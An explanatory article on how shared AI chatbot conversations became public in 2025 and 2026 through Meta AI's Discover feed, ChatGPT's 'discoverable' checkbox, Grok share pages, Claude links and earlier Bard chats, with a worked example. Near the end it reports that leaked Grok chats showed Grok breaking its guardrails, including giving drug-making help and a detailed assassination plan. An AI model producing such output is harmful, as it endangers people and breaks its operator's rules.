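# How shared AI conversations became public: share links, public feeds and search indexing

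## What happens when someone shares a chatbot conversation?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and Meta AI save conversations in the user's account. All four have let users share a conversation, either by creating a web page for it or by posting it to a feed inside the app. From June 2025, journalists and users found large numbers of shared conversations that anyone could read, first in Meta AI's app and then in Google and other search results. Some were about illness or court cases, and many of the people who shared conversations seem to have expected a much smaller audience.

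A conversation gets from a user's account to search results in several steps, taken by different people. In an invented example, Ruth, who runs a bakery, asks a chatbot how to tell her two employees that she may have to close the shop. She uploads last month's accounts, names the bakery, and mentions that her illness is part of the trouble. The answer is good, and she wants her sister Ellen to read it.

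### From the account to the open web

Chatbot conversations normally start out private, in the sense that no other user can open them, and Ruth's stays that way until she shares it. Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats* describes Claude chats as private by default, and Meta's help page for the Meta AI app uses almost the same words.

Ruth presses "Share". The chatbot creates a share link, a web address where a copy of this one conversation can be read, and she sends it to Ellen. The page is unlisted, which means that anyone with the address can open it, but it is not meant to appear in search results, feeds or directories. Only Ruth could create the link, but she has much less control over who receives it next, because Ellen can pass it on. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* says that a link sent to one person is still public, because there is no way to tie it to particular people.

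Ellen, meaning well, pastes the link into an open forum for small businesses and asks for advice. Ruth's page hasn't changed, but its address now appears on another page that search engines visit. Some days later, a search engine's program follows the link and reads the conversation, and the search engine adds the page to its results. The page is now listed, so strangers can find it without being given the address. A supplier who types the bakery's name into Google may learn that Ruth is ill.

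A user, a recipient or the provider can start the process that moves a shared conversation from unlisted to listed, and a search engine completes it. For a time in 2025, ChatGPT's sharing window had a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable". Ticking it allowed search engines to list the page. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) preserved the checkbox's wording in a screenshot in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences*. With Grok, the provider itself seems to have started the process. According to Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*, the company's website automatically published the links and left them open to search engines.

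### What Ellen sees when she opens the link

Ellen sees a snapshot, a copy of the conversation as it stood when Ruth shared it. If Ruth goes back to the chatbot that night to ask about her treatment, the link won't show the new messages unless she updates the snapshot. Claude's public links and links from personal ChatGPT accounts both work this way. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, links from the workspaces that companies and schools pay for can show later messages, but only to members of the same workspace.

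A snapshot usually starts with the first message, so someone who wants to share one answer also shares everything that led up to it. ChatGPT, however, lets users share a single response. A Claude snapshot includes every message up to the moment of sharing, along with any artifacts (Anthropic's name for the documents, small apps and other files that Claude makes during a chat).

Providers treat uploaded files differently. OpenAI warns that supported images and uploaded files can appear in a shared ChatGPT conversation, so Ruth's spreadsheet might be included. Claude leaves attached files out of the snapshot, along with raw data it has fetched from other services. But if the chatbot quoted last month's losses in its answer, the snapshot includes those figures even if it leaves out the spreadsheet. Anthropic warns about this for its personal finance feature, where figures from a user's linked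 accounts remain visible in the messages.

ChatGPT's shared conversations are anonymous by default, although some older links may display the name of the person who made them. But the conversation itself can still identify that person. Ruth typed the name of her bakery into the chat, so anyone in her town could work out who she is.

Ellen can read all of this without an account or password if the public link comes from Claude or a personal ChatGPT account. Users cannot set an expiry date on ChatGPT links, so the page stays open until somebody deletes the link or the conversation behind it. A reader with a ChatGPT account can also continue the conversation, which puts a separate copy in that reader's account. If Ruth later deletes the link, that does not remove the copy.

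Claude now has another way of sharing as its default, and it works quite differently. The sender enters an email address, and the recipient must sign in with that address to see the snapshot. Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people* says that a forwarded invitation will not open for anyone else. Had Ruth used it, Ellen's forum post would have led other readers to a sign-in page. (The invitation does carry Ruth's name, which is presumably no loss between sisters.)

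### An address that works as a key

A share link is a capability URL, an older kind of web address that gives access to anyone who has it. A site can control who reads a page in two broad ways, according to *Good Practices for Capability URLs*, which Jeni Tennison edited for the Technical Architecture Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body. The server can require proof of permission from each visitor, such as a password. Or the site can put the page at an address that nobody could guess, give that address only to the people who should have access, and require nothing further. Capability URLs use the second method. Password-reset emails and many online polls also use links of this kind.

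A share link is convenient because the reader needs no account and can pass access on without the owner's help. Tennison gives the example of someone arranging a meeting between several organisations, who sends the link to one person in each and trusts them to forward it to the right colleagues. Ellen relied on the same feature when she went to the forum. The drawback is that everyone normally has the same address, so the owner can't withdraw access from only some readers. Ruth cannot shut out the forum's readers without also shutting out her sister.

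Most people have seen this arrangement in online documents. Google Drive's help page lists three settings for a file. "Restricted" opens it only to people with access, "Anyone with the link" opens it to whoever has the address, and "Public" lets anyone find it through a Google search. The last two correspond closely to unlisted and listed. Claude's public sharing option had nearly the same label as the second setting. According to *Think before you link* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the chats exposed in July 2026 had been shared under "Anyone with a link".

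Sharing a chat differs from sharing a file on Drive. Drive shows the owner's name and email address to people who open a shared file, which at least reminds the owner that the file is a kind of publication. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*, also argues that shared chats are typically more sensitive than shared documents, because people use a chatbot to think through work, health and legal problems. Nolan offers no measurement of this, but it fits Ruth's case, since she is unlikely to have mentioned her illness in a document she was preparing for others.

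An attacker is very unlikely to find a well-made capability URL by guessing. Tennison recommends at least 120 bits of randomness, which allows about 1.3 × 10³⁶ different addresses. If a service had a billion such share links live and an attacker tried a billion addresses every second, finding the first one would take about 40 billion years on average.

The address gets out by duller means. People forward it or post it, as Ellen did. Tennison lists a good many other routes, most of which involve nobody deciding to publish anything:

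- Someone copies the address from the browser's address bar, over the user's shoulder or during a presentation.
- The browser's history and the web server's logs record it in plain text, and services that synchronise histories between devices receive it too.
- Browser toolbars and plug-ins can read the addresses of the pages a person visits.
- When a page loads an image or script from another site, or a reader follows a link on it, the browser may tell that other site which address the request came from.
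- Email services and link shorteners handle the address on its way to the recipient.
- A stray space can make the browser mistake a pasted address for a search query and send it to a search engine.
- Some browsers send the addresses of visited pages to their makers to check for fraudulent sites.

According to Tennison, any of these can supply addresses to a search engine and so put a supposedly hidden page into search results. Anthropic gave a narrower explanation after the July 2026 episode, saying that shared chats become searchable only after someone has posted them where a search engine can see them, such as a forum or social media, as reported in Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026). That is probably the most common route, but "only" looks too strong as a general rule if the W3C list is right. The list gives no frequencies, so it doesn't show how many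 pages reach search engines by the other routes.

*Comments on "Good Practices for Capability URLs" FPWD*, a W3C mailing-list reply to the first public working draft of February 2014, accepts that it is sometimes reasonable to gamble on an address staying secret. But it says the web in general was not designed to keep addresses secret, and that it would be a mistake to encourage people to rely on that secrecy.

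### How a search engine comes to list a page

No central register of web pages exists, so a search engine has to find addresses itself. Google's guide to its search engine describes two main sources: links on pages Google already knows, and sitemaps, which are lists of addresses that site owners submit. The link in Ellen's forum post is the first kind.

Next, the search engine crawls the page, using a program called a crawler to fetch and read it. The search engine normally then indexes the page by adding its address to the list from which it draws results. Indexing can also happen without crawling. If enough web pages link to an address, Google may list the bare address without having read the page.

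Sites have two standard ways to limit crawling and search listings, robots.txt and noindex. Robots.txt is a file that asks crawlers not to fetch certain addresses. Its main purpose is to keep crawlers from overloading a site's servers, and Google's *Introduction to robots.txt* says it is "not a mechanism for keeping a web page out of Google". Noindex is an instruction, placed in the page or in the header the server sends with it, that asks search engines not to list the page. Once Google's crawler has read the instruction, Google drops the page from its results even if other sites link to it, according to Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex*. The crawler must fetch the page to read the instruction, so if a site also blocks the page with robots.txt, the crawler may never see the noindex instruction and the page may still appear in results.

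Both are requests that a crawler can ignore. Anthropic now says that every publicly shared Claude chat carries noindex and that it gives search engines no sitemap of shared chats, but it acknowledges that it can't guarantee how every crawler will behave. A working noindex would have kept Ruth's page out of Google even after Ellen's post, but the forum's readers could still have opened the page using the address in the post.

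### Posting to a feed

Meta AI added a second kind of sharing, posting to a public feed. Its app, which Meta launched in April 2025, has a feed called Discover, where people see what other users have posted. At the launch, Meta (2025) promised that "nothing is shared to your feed unless you choose to post it". A screenshot that Willison took that August shows that the app offered two options. "Post to feed" would share the conversation "so anyone can see it and engage", and "Share a link" would create a link for specific people.

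If Ruth had chosen the first option, her conversation would have gone from private to listed in one step. The app shows the post to strangers, so no recipient has to forward it and no crawler has to find the page. Willison found the feed on the home screen when he opened the iPhone app. An unguessable address doesn't protect a post in the feed, because people can read it without knowing the address.

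Feed posts also show who shared them. According to Meta's help page, a user's profile information is publicly visible on anything shared to Discover; the profile requires a username and has room for a first and last name. Posts may also be visible outside the app. On a page about AI-generated videos, Meta tells users that their posts will appear in the feed, on their profile and in search results. By June 2025, SiliconANGLE's *Users of new Meta AI app unknowingly make chatbot logs public* (2025) had reported that people posted conversations they evidently did not mean to publish.

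### The episodes of 2025 and 2026

Five such episodes drew wide attention in a little over a year. Every exposed chat had passed through a sharing function, and none of the episodes was a break-in. A share link gives its reader no access to the rest of the user's account. Outsiders revealed each episode. Fortune (2025) credits the magazine Fast Company with finding the ChatGPT conversations. Forbes reported on Grok, and later covered Claude in Martin (2025), *Hundreds Of Anthropic Chatbot Transcripts Showed Up In Google Search*. In July 2026, users of the discussion site Reddit noticed that Claude's chats were back.

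| Date | Service | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Meta AI | Users posted personal chats to the Discover feed, apparently without realising that strangers would see them | SiliconANGLE |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT | Thousands of shared chats appeared in Google's results, and OpenAI withdrew the "discoverable" option | Fortune |
| August 2025 | Grok | Search engines turned out to have indexed more than 370,000 shared chats | Nolan |
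| September 2025 | Claude | Hundreds of shared chats appeared in Google's results | Martin |
| July 2026 | Claude | Shared chats appeared in Google's results again, this time along with artifacts | Nolan |

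## How did Meta AI's Discover feed show personal chats to strangers?

Meta released a standalone app for its Meta AI assistant on 29 April 2025, with spoken conversation as the main feature. People already used the assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. In the launch announcement, Meta promised that the assistant would remember things about its users and draw on their profiles and likes from Meta's other services. It also introduced the Discover feed as "a place to share and explore how others are using AI". Users could browse other people's prompts, the questions and instructions they had given the chatbot, and "remix" any they liked. The website version also had the feed.

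The feed suited pictures. 404 Media's *Meta Invents New Way to Humiliate Users With Feed of People's Chats* described many harmless requests for images and videos, and someone who enjoys a picture of a dog as a lifeguard may well want to make another. Few people want to remix a stranger's question about a rash, but the app accepted both kinds of post, and much of Meta's announcement presented the assistant as something personal. About a week after the launch, Fast Company Middle East's *Meta’s AI social feed is a privacy disaster waiting to happen* warned that questions about embarrassing symptoms or failing marriages could soon be visible to anyone scrolling through the app.

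Some people got the Discover feed without looking for a chatbot. Owners of Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses had managed them through an app called Meta View, which an update turned into Meta AI. The technology site Gizmodo thought the feed was arguably one of the biggest changes, and doubted that everyone using the app had taken in what was new. On its page about the switch, Meta did repeat to these owners its launch promise that only what they chose to share would be public.

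### Share, preview, post

A conversation appeared in the feed only if the user went through a short series of screens. Malwarebytes' *Your Meta AI chats might be public, and it’s not a bug* described these steps on 13 June 2025, shortly before reports of a new warning.

After asking a question, the user could press a "share" button, but the label didn't make clear who would see the result. On a phone, a share button usually opens a panel called a share sheet, where the user picks a person or another app to send something to. Someone like Ruth, with her sister in mind, would expect to pick Ellen there. Malwarebytes describes no such choice in Meta's app, where the button led straight to a preview.

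The preview showed users the conversation as a post. The process also included "a small disclaimer", according to Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025), which doesn't give the disclaimer's wording. But critics thought the screens didn't plainly show who would see the post. Android Authority believed that many users thought the share button saved the chat privately. The preview is consistent with that mistake, since an app might also show people what they are about to save.

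The last step was to publish. The conversation then went into the feed, where other users could read it.

If the user backed out before that, the chat stayed private. The better-supported account is that users posted the chats themselves, even if some had little understanding of what they were doing. Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'* is critical of Meta but accepts that the app did not share chat histories by default. Justine Moore, a venture capitalist whose thread on X helped draw attention to the feed, made the same point, as MediaPost's *Meta AI Personal Chats Appearing In Public Search Feed* reported. Some coverage gave a different impression. 404 Media wrote that the app "is posting users' conversations", and CPO Magazine's *Meta AI Adds Warning That All Prompts, Including Those With Personal Information* claimed that the feed could pull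 prompts from any earlier conversation.

Asking the chatbot was not much help to users who were unsure. When Malwarebytes asked Meta AI how to stop it from sharing their conversation with the rest of the world, the answer covered the use of chats for training and pointed to Meta's Privacy Center but did not mention the share button.

### What journalists found in June 2025

According to Engadget, strange personal posts had been appearing since the launch in April, but they drew much more attention in the second week of June, after Moore and other social media users began posting examples. Android Authority's writer saw confessions, medical questions and legal dilemmas within minutes of signing up, and Malwarebytes found an employment dispute at first glance. Other reporters found tax questions and attempts at self-diagnosis, and Digital Watch's *Meta AI adds pop-up warning after users share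 sensitive info* also lists break-ups and private photo edits.

Malwarebytes mentions audio clips and images among the posts, as well as text, and CPO Magazine mentions pictures that people had uploaded for editing. The app encourages people to talk, and if a clip includes the user's voice, friends and colleagues may recognise it even if the user never gives a name.

A few posts contained fairly direct evidence of a mistake. Engadget found a user who had added a request for privacy to his public posts, apparently to hide them. Android Authority describes another who asked for his phone number to be removed, but the request failed and became public too. Both seem to have thought they could ask the chatbot to take back what they had posted.

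It is much harder to say how common such mistakes were. The journalists looked for embarrassing posts and found them, but none counted how many there were in a sample of the feed. Moore's remark that the feed was "almost entirely boomers" was also an impression. Malwarebytes gives Meta AI a billion monthly users, but that figure covers the whole assistant, which most people could already reach through WhatsApp or Facebook, so it isn't a count of people who used the app with the feed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also has an entry on the episode in its incident monitor. *Meta AI App's Public Feed Exposes Users' Sensitive Data* (2025) describes privacy violations and emotional distress but adds little to the press reports. An AI system generated the summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as an official view.

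### Names on the posts

404 Media's reporter said he could "trivially" connect the chats to real people in almost all cases because users logged in to the app with an Instagram or Facebook account. His claim is based on his own attempts, and he did not say how many he made. But the explanation is plausible, since Discover posts include the user's profile information.

This made a Discover post more revealing than most shared chats in search results. A stranger who finds an anonymous ChatGPT conversation through Google has to work out from the text who wrote it. On Discover, Ruth's profile could have identified her even if she had left out the name of her bakery. An Instagram or Facebook profile can also lead a reader to someone's friends, family and employer.

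Rachel Tobac, who runs the security firm SocialProof Security, posted about the feed on X. Her main complaint was that people were putting sensitive information on a public feed "with their identity linked", in MediaPost's summary. Readers could remain anonymous, at least sometimes. Malwarebytes' writer read the employment dispute without logging in.

Separately from the login, Meta invited users to connect their Facebook and Instagram accounts so that the assistant could draw on both for more personal answers. Engadget's *Meta’s ChatGPT competitor includes conversational voice chat and a social feed* suggested at the launch that people who didn't want this should check their privacy settings. Turning off the connection would not have made a public post anonymous, since the post would still carry the user's profile.

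### Was it enough that sharing took several steps?

Defending the feed, Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts told WIRED that chats stay private unless users go through a multistep process to share them, according to Malwarebytes. A spokesperson later told Engadget that Meta meant the process to have a degree of friction, a design term for making an action slightly harder so that people stop and think.

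Critics said the app did not make it clear enough to users what they were sharing. In *Meta* (2025), a petition page, the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, objected that the app had "no clear iconography, no familiar cues about sharing like in other Meta apps". Tobac added that people did not expect their prompts to end up in a public feed because the other chatbots they had used did not have one. The Week (2025) similarly guessed that most users thought the app was like ChatGPT and did not know how much it had in common with Instagram and Facebook.

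Meta was right that users had to act before a chat was published, which rebuts the stronger accusation that the company was publishing private chats on its own. It answers Mozilla and Tobac much less well, because a person who believes that the share button saves a copy will go through the preview and confirm just as readily as someone who wants an audience. An extra screen only helps if it contains something that would change the user's mind, and the original disclaimer, whatever its wording, evidently failed to do that for some people.

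Probably few users meant to publish tax records or confessions of affairs under their own profiles. But a reporter can't always tell from the posts alone who made a mistake, because some people choose to discuss illnesses and divorces in public under their own names.

### Mozilla's petition

Mozilla's petition exists in at least two versions. In an undated one, which is probably the earlier, the Mozilla Foundation told Meta to shut down the feed until it had real privacy protections. It also wanted:

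- no public sharing option unless a user had enabled it with informed consent
- a figure for how many users had shared private information without knowing it
- an easy way, across all of Meta's platforms, to keep user data out of AI training
- a notice to everyone whose conversations might have become public, with the means to delete them permanently.

By 12 June more than 10,000 people had signed, and Meta had contacted the foundation. Mozilla then published a milder list of requests, all about the app's design. It asked Meta to add clear visual signs when a prompt and its answer were about to become public, to give better explanations both at the moment of sharing and wherever the shared content appeared, and to follow familiar conventions such as the phone's standard share sheet. Mozilla also kept its request that Meta notify people who had already posted and tell them how to delete what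 they hadn't meant to share.

Mozilla's new list left out the demand for a shutdown and the demands about AI training and the number of people affected. Mozilla doesn't explain the change. The new list was certainly easier for Meta to accept, but knowing how many people were affected would have settled much of the argument about how often people posted by mistake.

In a 3 July update, the Mozilla Foundation reported that Meta had responded by "briefly implementing a mandatory warning screen", and asked the company to make it permanent. Mozilla presents the screen as a result of the petition. The petition may have prompted it, but Meta was also facing a week of very bad press and did not answer Engadget's questions about why it had added the warning.

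### What Meta changed

Business Insider was the first to notice the new warning, in mid-June. According to Digital Watch, a user who tapped "Share" now saw a message that began "Prompts you post are public and visible to everyone." In the same message, Meta said it might suggest the user's prompts on its other apps and advised against sharing personal or sensitive information. The button below the message was labelled "Post to feed".

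These changes were an improvement because the warning named the audience in plain words and the new label made clear where the conversation was going. But Engadget noticed that the message seemed to appear only the first time someone shared. A user who dismissed it while posting a cartoon of a cat might see no warning two months later when sharing a conversation about a divorce. The one-time display may be what Mozilla meant by "briefly", or Meta may have withdrawn the screen altogether by July.

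People who had already posted could make all their public prompts visible only to themselves in the app's settings, under "Data & Privacy" and then "Manage your information". Malwarebytes described this setting before the press had noticed the warning. The setting was useful to people who knew there was a problem, but anyone who believed that "Share" had saved a private copy had no reason to look for it. Mozilla's request for a notice mattered for that reason, and its July update still lists the notice among the things Meta had yet to do.

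Engadget reported that Business Insider had found far fewer text conversations from users in the feed, with AI-generated images and videos in their place. Engadget couldn't tell whether the change would last. CPO Magazine described a feed that mostly carried content from official Meta accounts but still sometimes showed random users' conversations. Showing fewer personal chats would mean fewer strangers saw them, but it would not by itself make old posts private.

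Willison's August screenshot shows two options, posting to the feed or creating a link for specific people. This suggests that Meta had changed the sharing screen again, unless the June reports had missed the link option. Ruth would have had a much better chance of avoiding a public post with this version, because it showed the link she wanted next to the option to post to the feed.

Nolan reported on 22 August 2025 that Google had also indexed posts from Discover and, citing Business Insider, that Meta still allowed search engines to index shared conversations. In June, Meta had warned users that their posts were visible to everyone, which literally includes people using Google. But the warning did not mention search engines, and a user might reasonably have read "everyone" as everyone on the app.

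### The feed in 2026

There is little information from 2026. In June, Meta agreed to drop "For You", a different feed in the same app, after the technology site The Verge asked about it. AI generated the topics, text and pictures of the feed's clickbait stories, according to the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, which was relaying The Verge's reporting (*Meta built an AI feed that generated fake clickbait "news" articles*, 2026). "For You" did not consist of users' conversations, so its removal does not show whether people can still post their chats.

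Discover still seems to exist. On a help page available in August 2026, Meta invited owners of its smart glasses to "engage with others" through the Discover feed. This is weak evidence, because companies often leave help pages up after a product has changed. Meta's page on AI-generated videos also mentions a feed, which fits the move towards pictures and video that Business Insider noticed in June 2025. Public posting is probably still part of the app, but it's unclear how often personal text conversations now appear in the feed.

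## How did shared ChatGPT and Grok chats reach Google in the summer of 2025?

The ChatGPT and Grok chats that journalists found in July and August 2025 became public through share links like Ruth's, not through a feed like Meta's. Users created the links, and Google and other search engines then listed the pages. Google had faced a similar problem with its own chatbot two years earlier.

### Bard in Google's results, 2023

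In September 2023, Google added share links to Bard, the chatbot it has since renamed Gemini. About a week later Gagan Ghotra, a consultant in search engine optimisation (SEO, helping web pages rank well in search results), noticed other people's Bard chats in Google. Schwartz, in *Google to block Bard’s shared chats from showing in Google Search*, explains that Ghotra had used a site search, which limits the results to addresses with a given beginning. All Bard share links began the same way, so anyone who knew this could find strangers' chats with a single search. ThreatDown's *Google’s Bard conversations turn up in search results* reported 464 results from the same search.

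Google had forgotten to block its own crawler from Bard's shared chats. According to Search Engine Roundtable (2023), a blog about search engines, Bard's robots.txt file did not exclude them. Willison said in Fast Company's *Google was accidentally leaking its Bard AI chats into public search results* that the pages apparently had no noindex instruction either, and that ChatGPT's share pages already contained code to stop search engines from listing them.

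Google had picked a few of the Bard chats as featured snippets, the extracts it sometimes places above the ordinary results, so a stranger's chat could be the first answer someone read. Search Engine Roundtable also pointed out that Bard could check its answers against Google Search, so a Bard chat listed there might help to confirm Bard's own mistakes.

Peter Liu, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, quickly explained that Google had listed only chats that users had shared. Critics replied that those users had meant to share with a few people they had chosen. Willison pointed to the wording of Bard's option, "Let anyone with the link see what you've selected", which suggests that people without the link won't see it. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face thought users would reasonably expect Bard to work like Google Docs and Drive, which warn business customers about sharing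 files outside their organisation.

Danny Sullivan, Google's public liaison for search, said on 26 September that Google had not meant to index the chats. The Bard team blocked crawlers with robots.txt about a day later. Robots.txt doesn't reliably keep pages out of search results, because Google can list an address that its crawler has never read. Glenn Gabe, another SEO consultant, pointed this out on X and advised the Bard team to request removal as well. The chats had disappeared from the results by 28 September.

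Jack Krawczyk of the Bard team then said that Google had indexed only some of the shared chats, and that the link to each of these also appeared on a blog, a forum or another public page. This is what happened to Ruth's chat when Ellen asked the forum for advice. If Krawczyk was right, Google did not list the chats of Bard users whose links stayed in private messages.

### ChatGPT's checkbox

On 26 April 2025, OpenAI still told users on its help page that search engines did not index shared links. By 28 April, it had changed the page to say that shared links would not appear in search results "by default", but that users could choose to let search engines index them. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* quotes both versions from archived copies of the page.

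The two dates suggest that OpenAI introduced the option at the end of April and kept it for about three months. The timing is approximate because companies don't always update a help page on the day they change a product. Goodwin, in *ChatGPT kills Google-indexable chats over privacy fears*, says the option "rolled out quietly".

Willison's screenshot shows the window users saw after choosing to share a chat. Under the heading "Public link created", a short text told users that they could manage their shared chats in the settings. Below that was an unchecked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", followed by the words "Allows it to be shown in web searches", which Engadget's *OpenAI is removing ChatGPT conversations from Google* describes as being in a smaller, greyer font. The window also showed the link, a black "Copy link" button, and icons for posting to LinkedIn, Reddit and X.

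The link already existed when the checkbox appeared, so Ruth could have copied it, sent it to Ellen and ignored the box. According to OpenAI, search engines would then not have shown her chat. But a user in a hurry might easily have thought that ticking the box was part of making the link. The word "public" in the heading did little to clarify this, because every share link was public, whether or not the user ticked the box. Willison thought the confusion was understandable, because users had to know a lot about search engines to follow the wording.

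OpenAI intended the option to help people find useful conversations. VentureBeat compares the idea to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers have built a large public collection of questions and answers. Someone who gets a clear explanation of a tax form or a broken boiler may be happy for others to find it. But OpenAI offered the option to everyone who wanted to send a chat to a friend, and most of them were presumably not thinking about publishing.

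### OpenAI withdraws the option

In a story that CPO Magazine dates to 30 July 2025, Fast Company reported that Google was listing thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations. Much as Ghotra had, its reporter ran a site search for part of the address that ChatGPT's share links have in common. Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations* reports nearly 4,500 results and says this was probably not the full count. Many of the chats contained nothing personal, but others dealt with addiction, abuse or mental illness, and some included details that might identify the user.

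The magazine said that users had to make a chat discoverable themselves, but doubted that they understood this. It suggested that someone might press "Share" just to send a chat to a close friend over WhatsApp or save the address for later. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, told the magazine that she was shocked. She said she had known that such data was not private, but that "not private" can mean many things, and she had not expected to see chats this sensitive in Google.

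OpenAI at first defended the checkbox as "sufficiently clear". Engadget attributes the phrase to Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, and says it appeared in Fast Company's report. Fortune attributes it to OpenAI. Fast Company's Middle East edition doesn't include the remark and says that OpenAI declined to comment, so the magazine may have added the defence to a later version of the article.

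On Thursday 31 July, Stuckey announced on X that OpenAI had removed the option and that the change would reach all users by the next morning. He called it a "short-lived experiment" which had "introduced too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to". He also stressed that users had to opt in by picking a chat and then ticking the box. One X user replied with a screenshot of OpenAI's old assurance that shared links would not show up in public search results, and asked him to explain it. The likely explanation, based on archived help pages, is that the assurance had been out of date since April.

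Some people thought OpenAI had given in too easily. One of them wrote on X, in a post that VentureBeat quotes, "Don't reduce functionality because people can't read", and added that the defaults were safe. Another user argued that sharing potentially private information should take more than a checkbox, or that the option should not exist. Jeffrey Emanuel, whom VentureBeat describes as a product development expert, suggested that OpenAI ask how bad the result would be if a fifth of the population misunderstood and misused a future feature.

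The defender was right that a box left unticked by default is much better than a ticked one, and people who left it alone should have been safe. But this was a weak reason to keep the option, because anyone who wants to publish a chat can copy the text onto a blog or forum, where search engines will find it. OpenAI therefore took very little away from those users by removing the box. Willison also thought that the harm to people who ticked it by mistake was much greater than the benefit to the few who wanted it.

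### Clearing the results

Removing the checkbox did not remove chats that search engines had already indexed. According to *ChatGPT Chats Were Indexed Then Removed From Search but Still Remain Online*, a blog post by the marketing agency Growtika, OpenAI added noindex to its share pages, along with nofollow, an instruction to search engines not to follow the links on a page. It also asked Google to remove the pages. The request was useful because crawlers might not revisit the pages and find the noindex instruction for some time. Growtika says tens of thousands of links disappeared from the results.

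But each search engine keeps its own index, so the chats did not disappear from all of them at once. By 4 August most had gone from Google, but Bing, DuckDuckGo and Brave still showed some, according to Constantinescu (2025), in *OpenAI Pulls ‘Make Chat Discoverable’ Feature from ChatGPT to Safeguard Privacy*. OpenAI warned that indexed chats might stay in search results for a time because search engines store copies, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Is Pulling Shared ChatGPT Chats From Google Search*. Delisting did not close the share pages to people who had the address, or remove the copies that researchers and web archives had made.

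Until April 2025, users could find a plain answer in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* to whether a shared chat might appear in Google. OpenAI still described the search option there just after Stuckey's announcement, but in the June 2026 version the company doesn't mention search engines.

### Did Google list only the chats with a ticked box?

OpenAI says that users had to tick a box before Google could list their shared chats, and this is probably correct. Stuckey said so, and OpenAI had told users the same on its help page since April. The press mostly repeated this, but all these accounts seem to go back to OpenAI. An independent test would have been better evidence. Someone could have made a few dozen share links, ticked the box for half of them, put them all on one public page and checked which ones Google listed. This would have been easy until 31 July, though hardly anyone had a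 reason to do it before Fast Company's report.

Devine's article, *ChatGPT chats will now show up in Google search, which is alarming*, doesn't quite fit OpenAI's account. He told readers that there was no mention of Google when they clicked the share button, and that people could find anything in a shared chat through Google. He may have used a version of ChatGPT without the checkbox, overlooked it, or meant only the button itself, since the checkbox appeared in the window that followed. His article therefore doesn't show that Google listed chats when the checkbox was left unticked.

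For the checkbox to work as described, OpenAI had to include noindex on a shared chat's page if the user left the box empty and omit it if the user ticked the box. Growtika reports that OpenAI added noindex to shared pages during the clean-up, as one would expect if the pages with a ticked box had lacked it. But this doesn't show whether every page with an empty box had carried the instruction all along.

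It's also unclear whether the checkbox appeared on every device. An article on an AI productivity website, *4,500+ ChatGPT Conversations Were Publicly Searchable on Google*, claims without a source that it did not appear on mobile, so mobile users could neither see nor control the setting. If both this claim and OpenAI's account are true, mobile users were the safest, because they had no box to tick by accident. They would have been at risk only if Google listed chats shared with the box unticked, and the article offers no evidence of that.

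The claim about phones is plausible. In its June 2026 FAQ, OpenAI says users see a preview of the chat when they share it from a desktop browser, whereas a phone's browser may open the phone's share sheet. The phone's operating system supplies that sheet, so OpenAI could not easily have added a checkbox to it. But the FAQ describes ChatGPT a year later, and OpenAI may have changed the sharing windows in between.

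Stuckey's statement also doesn't explain how Google learned the addresses. Ticking the box removed an obstacle, but Google still had to find the page. In Bard's case, Krawczyk said that Google had found the links on public pages, and many ChatGPT links were certainly on such pages too. *ShareChat* (2025), a paper presenting a collection of shared chatbot conversations, notes that people often post share links on X, Reddit and Discord, and ChatGPT's sharing window had buttons for two of these. But Fast Company imagined users who sent a link over WhatsApp or kept it for themselves, and Google would not normally see those links. Perhaps more users had posted their links in public than the coverage implied. Or OpenAI may have passed the addresses of ticked chats to search engines, for example in a sitemap, since the feature was meant to make chats easier to find.

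### Grok had no checkbox

On 20 August 2025, less than three weeks after Stuckey's announcement, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok. eWeek's *Grok AI's Share Feature Exposed Thousands of User Chats on Google* (2025) reports that Bing and DuckDuckGo had listed Grok chats too. Forbes, as quoted by VICE, found that pressing "share" published the conversation on Grok's website "without warning or a disclaimer to the user". If Ruth had used Grok, her chat might have ended up in Google even if Ellen had never visited the forum.

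It isn't certain how the search engines found so many addresses. xAI may have left out the instructions that keep search engines away, as Google did with Bard. Search engines could then have listed any chat whose link they found on the web. But PC Gamer and Nolan both reported that Grok's website itself published each address after creating it. The large total also suggests this, since users would otherwise have had to post an enormous number of links in public. That is still possible, because Grok is built into X, where people post links all day.

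Reporters found both harmless and sensitive chats, as they had with ChatGPT. Strangers seem to have been able to open uploaded files too. Briefly's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats accidentally published* mentions spreadsheets and images among them, but this is second-hand, because Briefly summarises other outlets' news. If it is correct, the exposure was considerably worse. Strangers could have opened Ruth's whole spreadsheet, which may have included her employees' wages.

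Some of the chats were embarrassing for xAI. PC Gamer, citing Forbes, lists conversations about making drugs and one in which Grok produced a detailed plan to assassinate Elon Musk, xAI's owner. Landymore, in *A Huge Number of Grok AI Chats Just Leaked*, writes that in many of the chats Grok broke its guardrails, the restrictions meant to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous answers. xAI's terms of service forbid using Grok for "critically harming human life" (Fortune, 2025). Once a search engine lists such a chat, people who never asked Grok for the answer can also find it.

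"Many" is imprecise, however, and the reporters naturally picked out the most alarming pages, as others had done with Meta's feed. Their examples also don't show how many users were asking seriously and how many were trying to provoke the chatbot into saying something outrageous, which people often do to share the result.

PC Gamer also wrote in its headline that the chats were listed "despite Grok's claims to the contrary". If the claims came from the chatbot, users had little reason to rely on them, because a chatbot has no special knowledge of how its maker's website treats search engines. Meta's assistant had also been little help with such questions.

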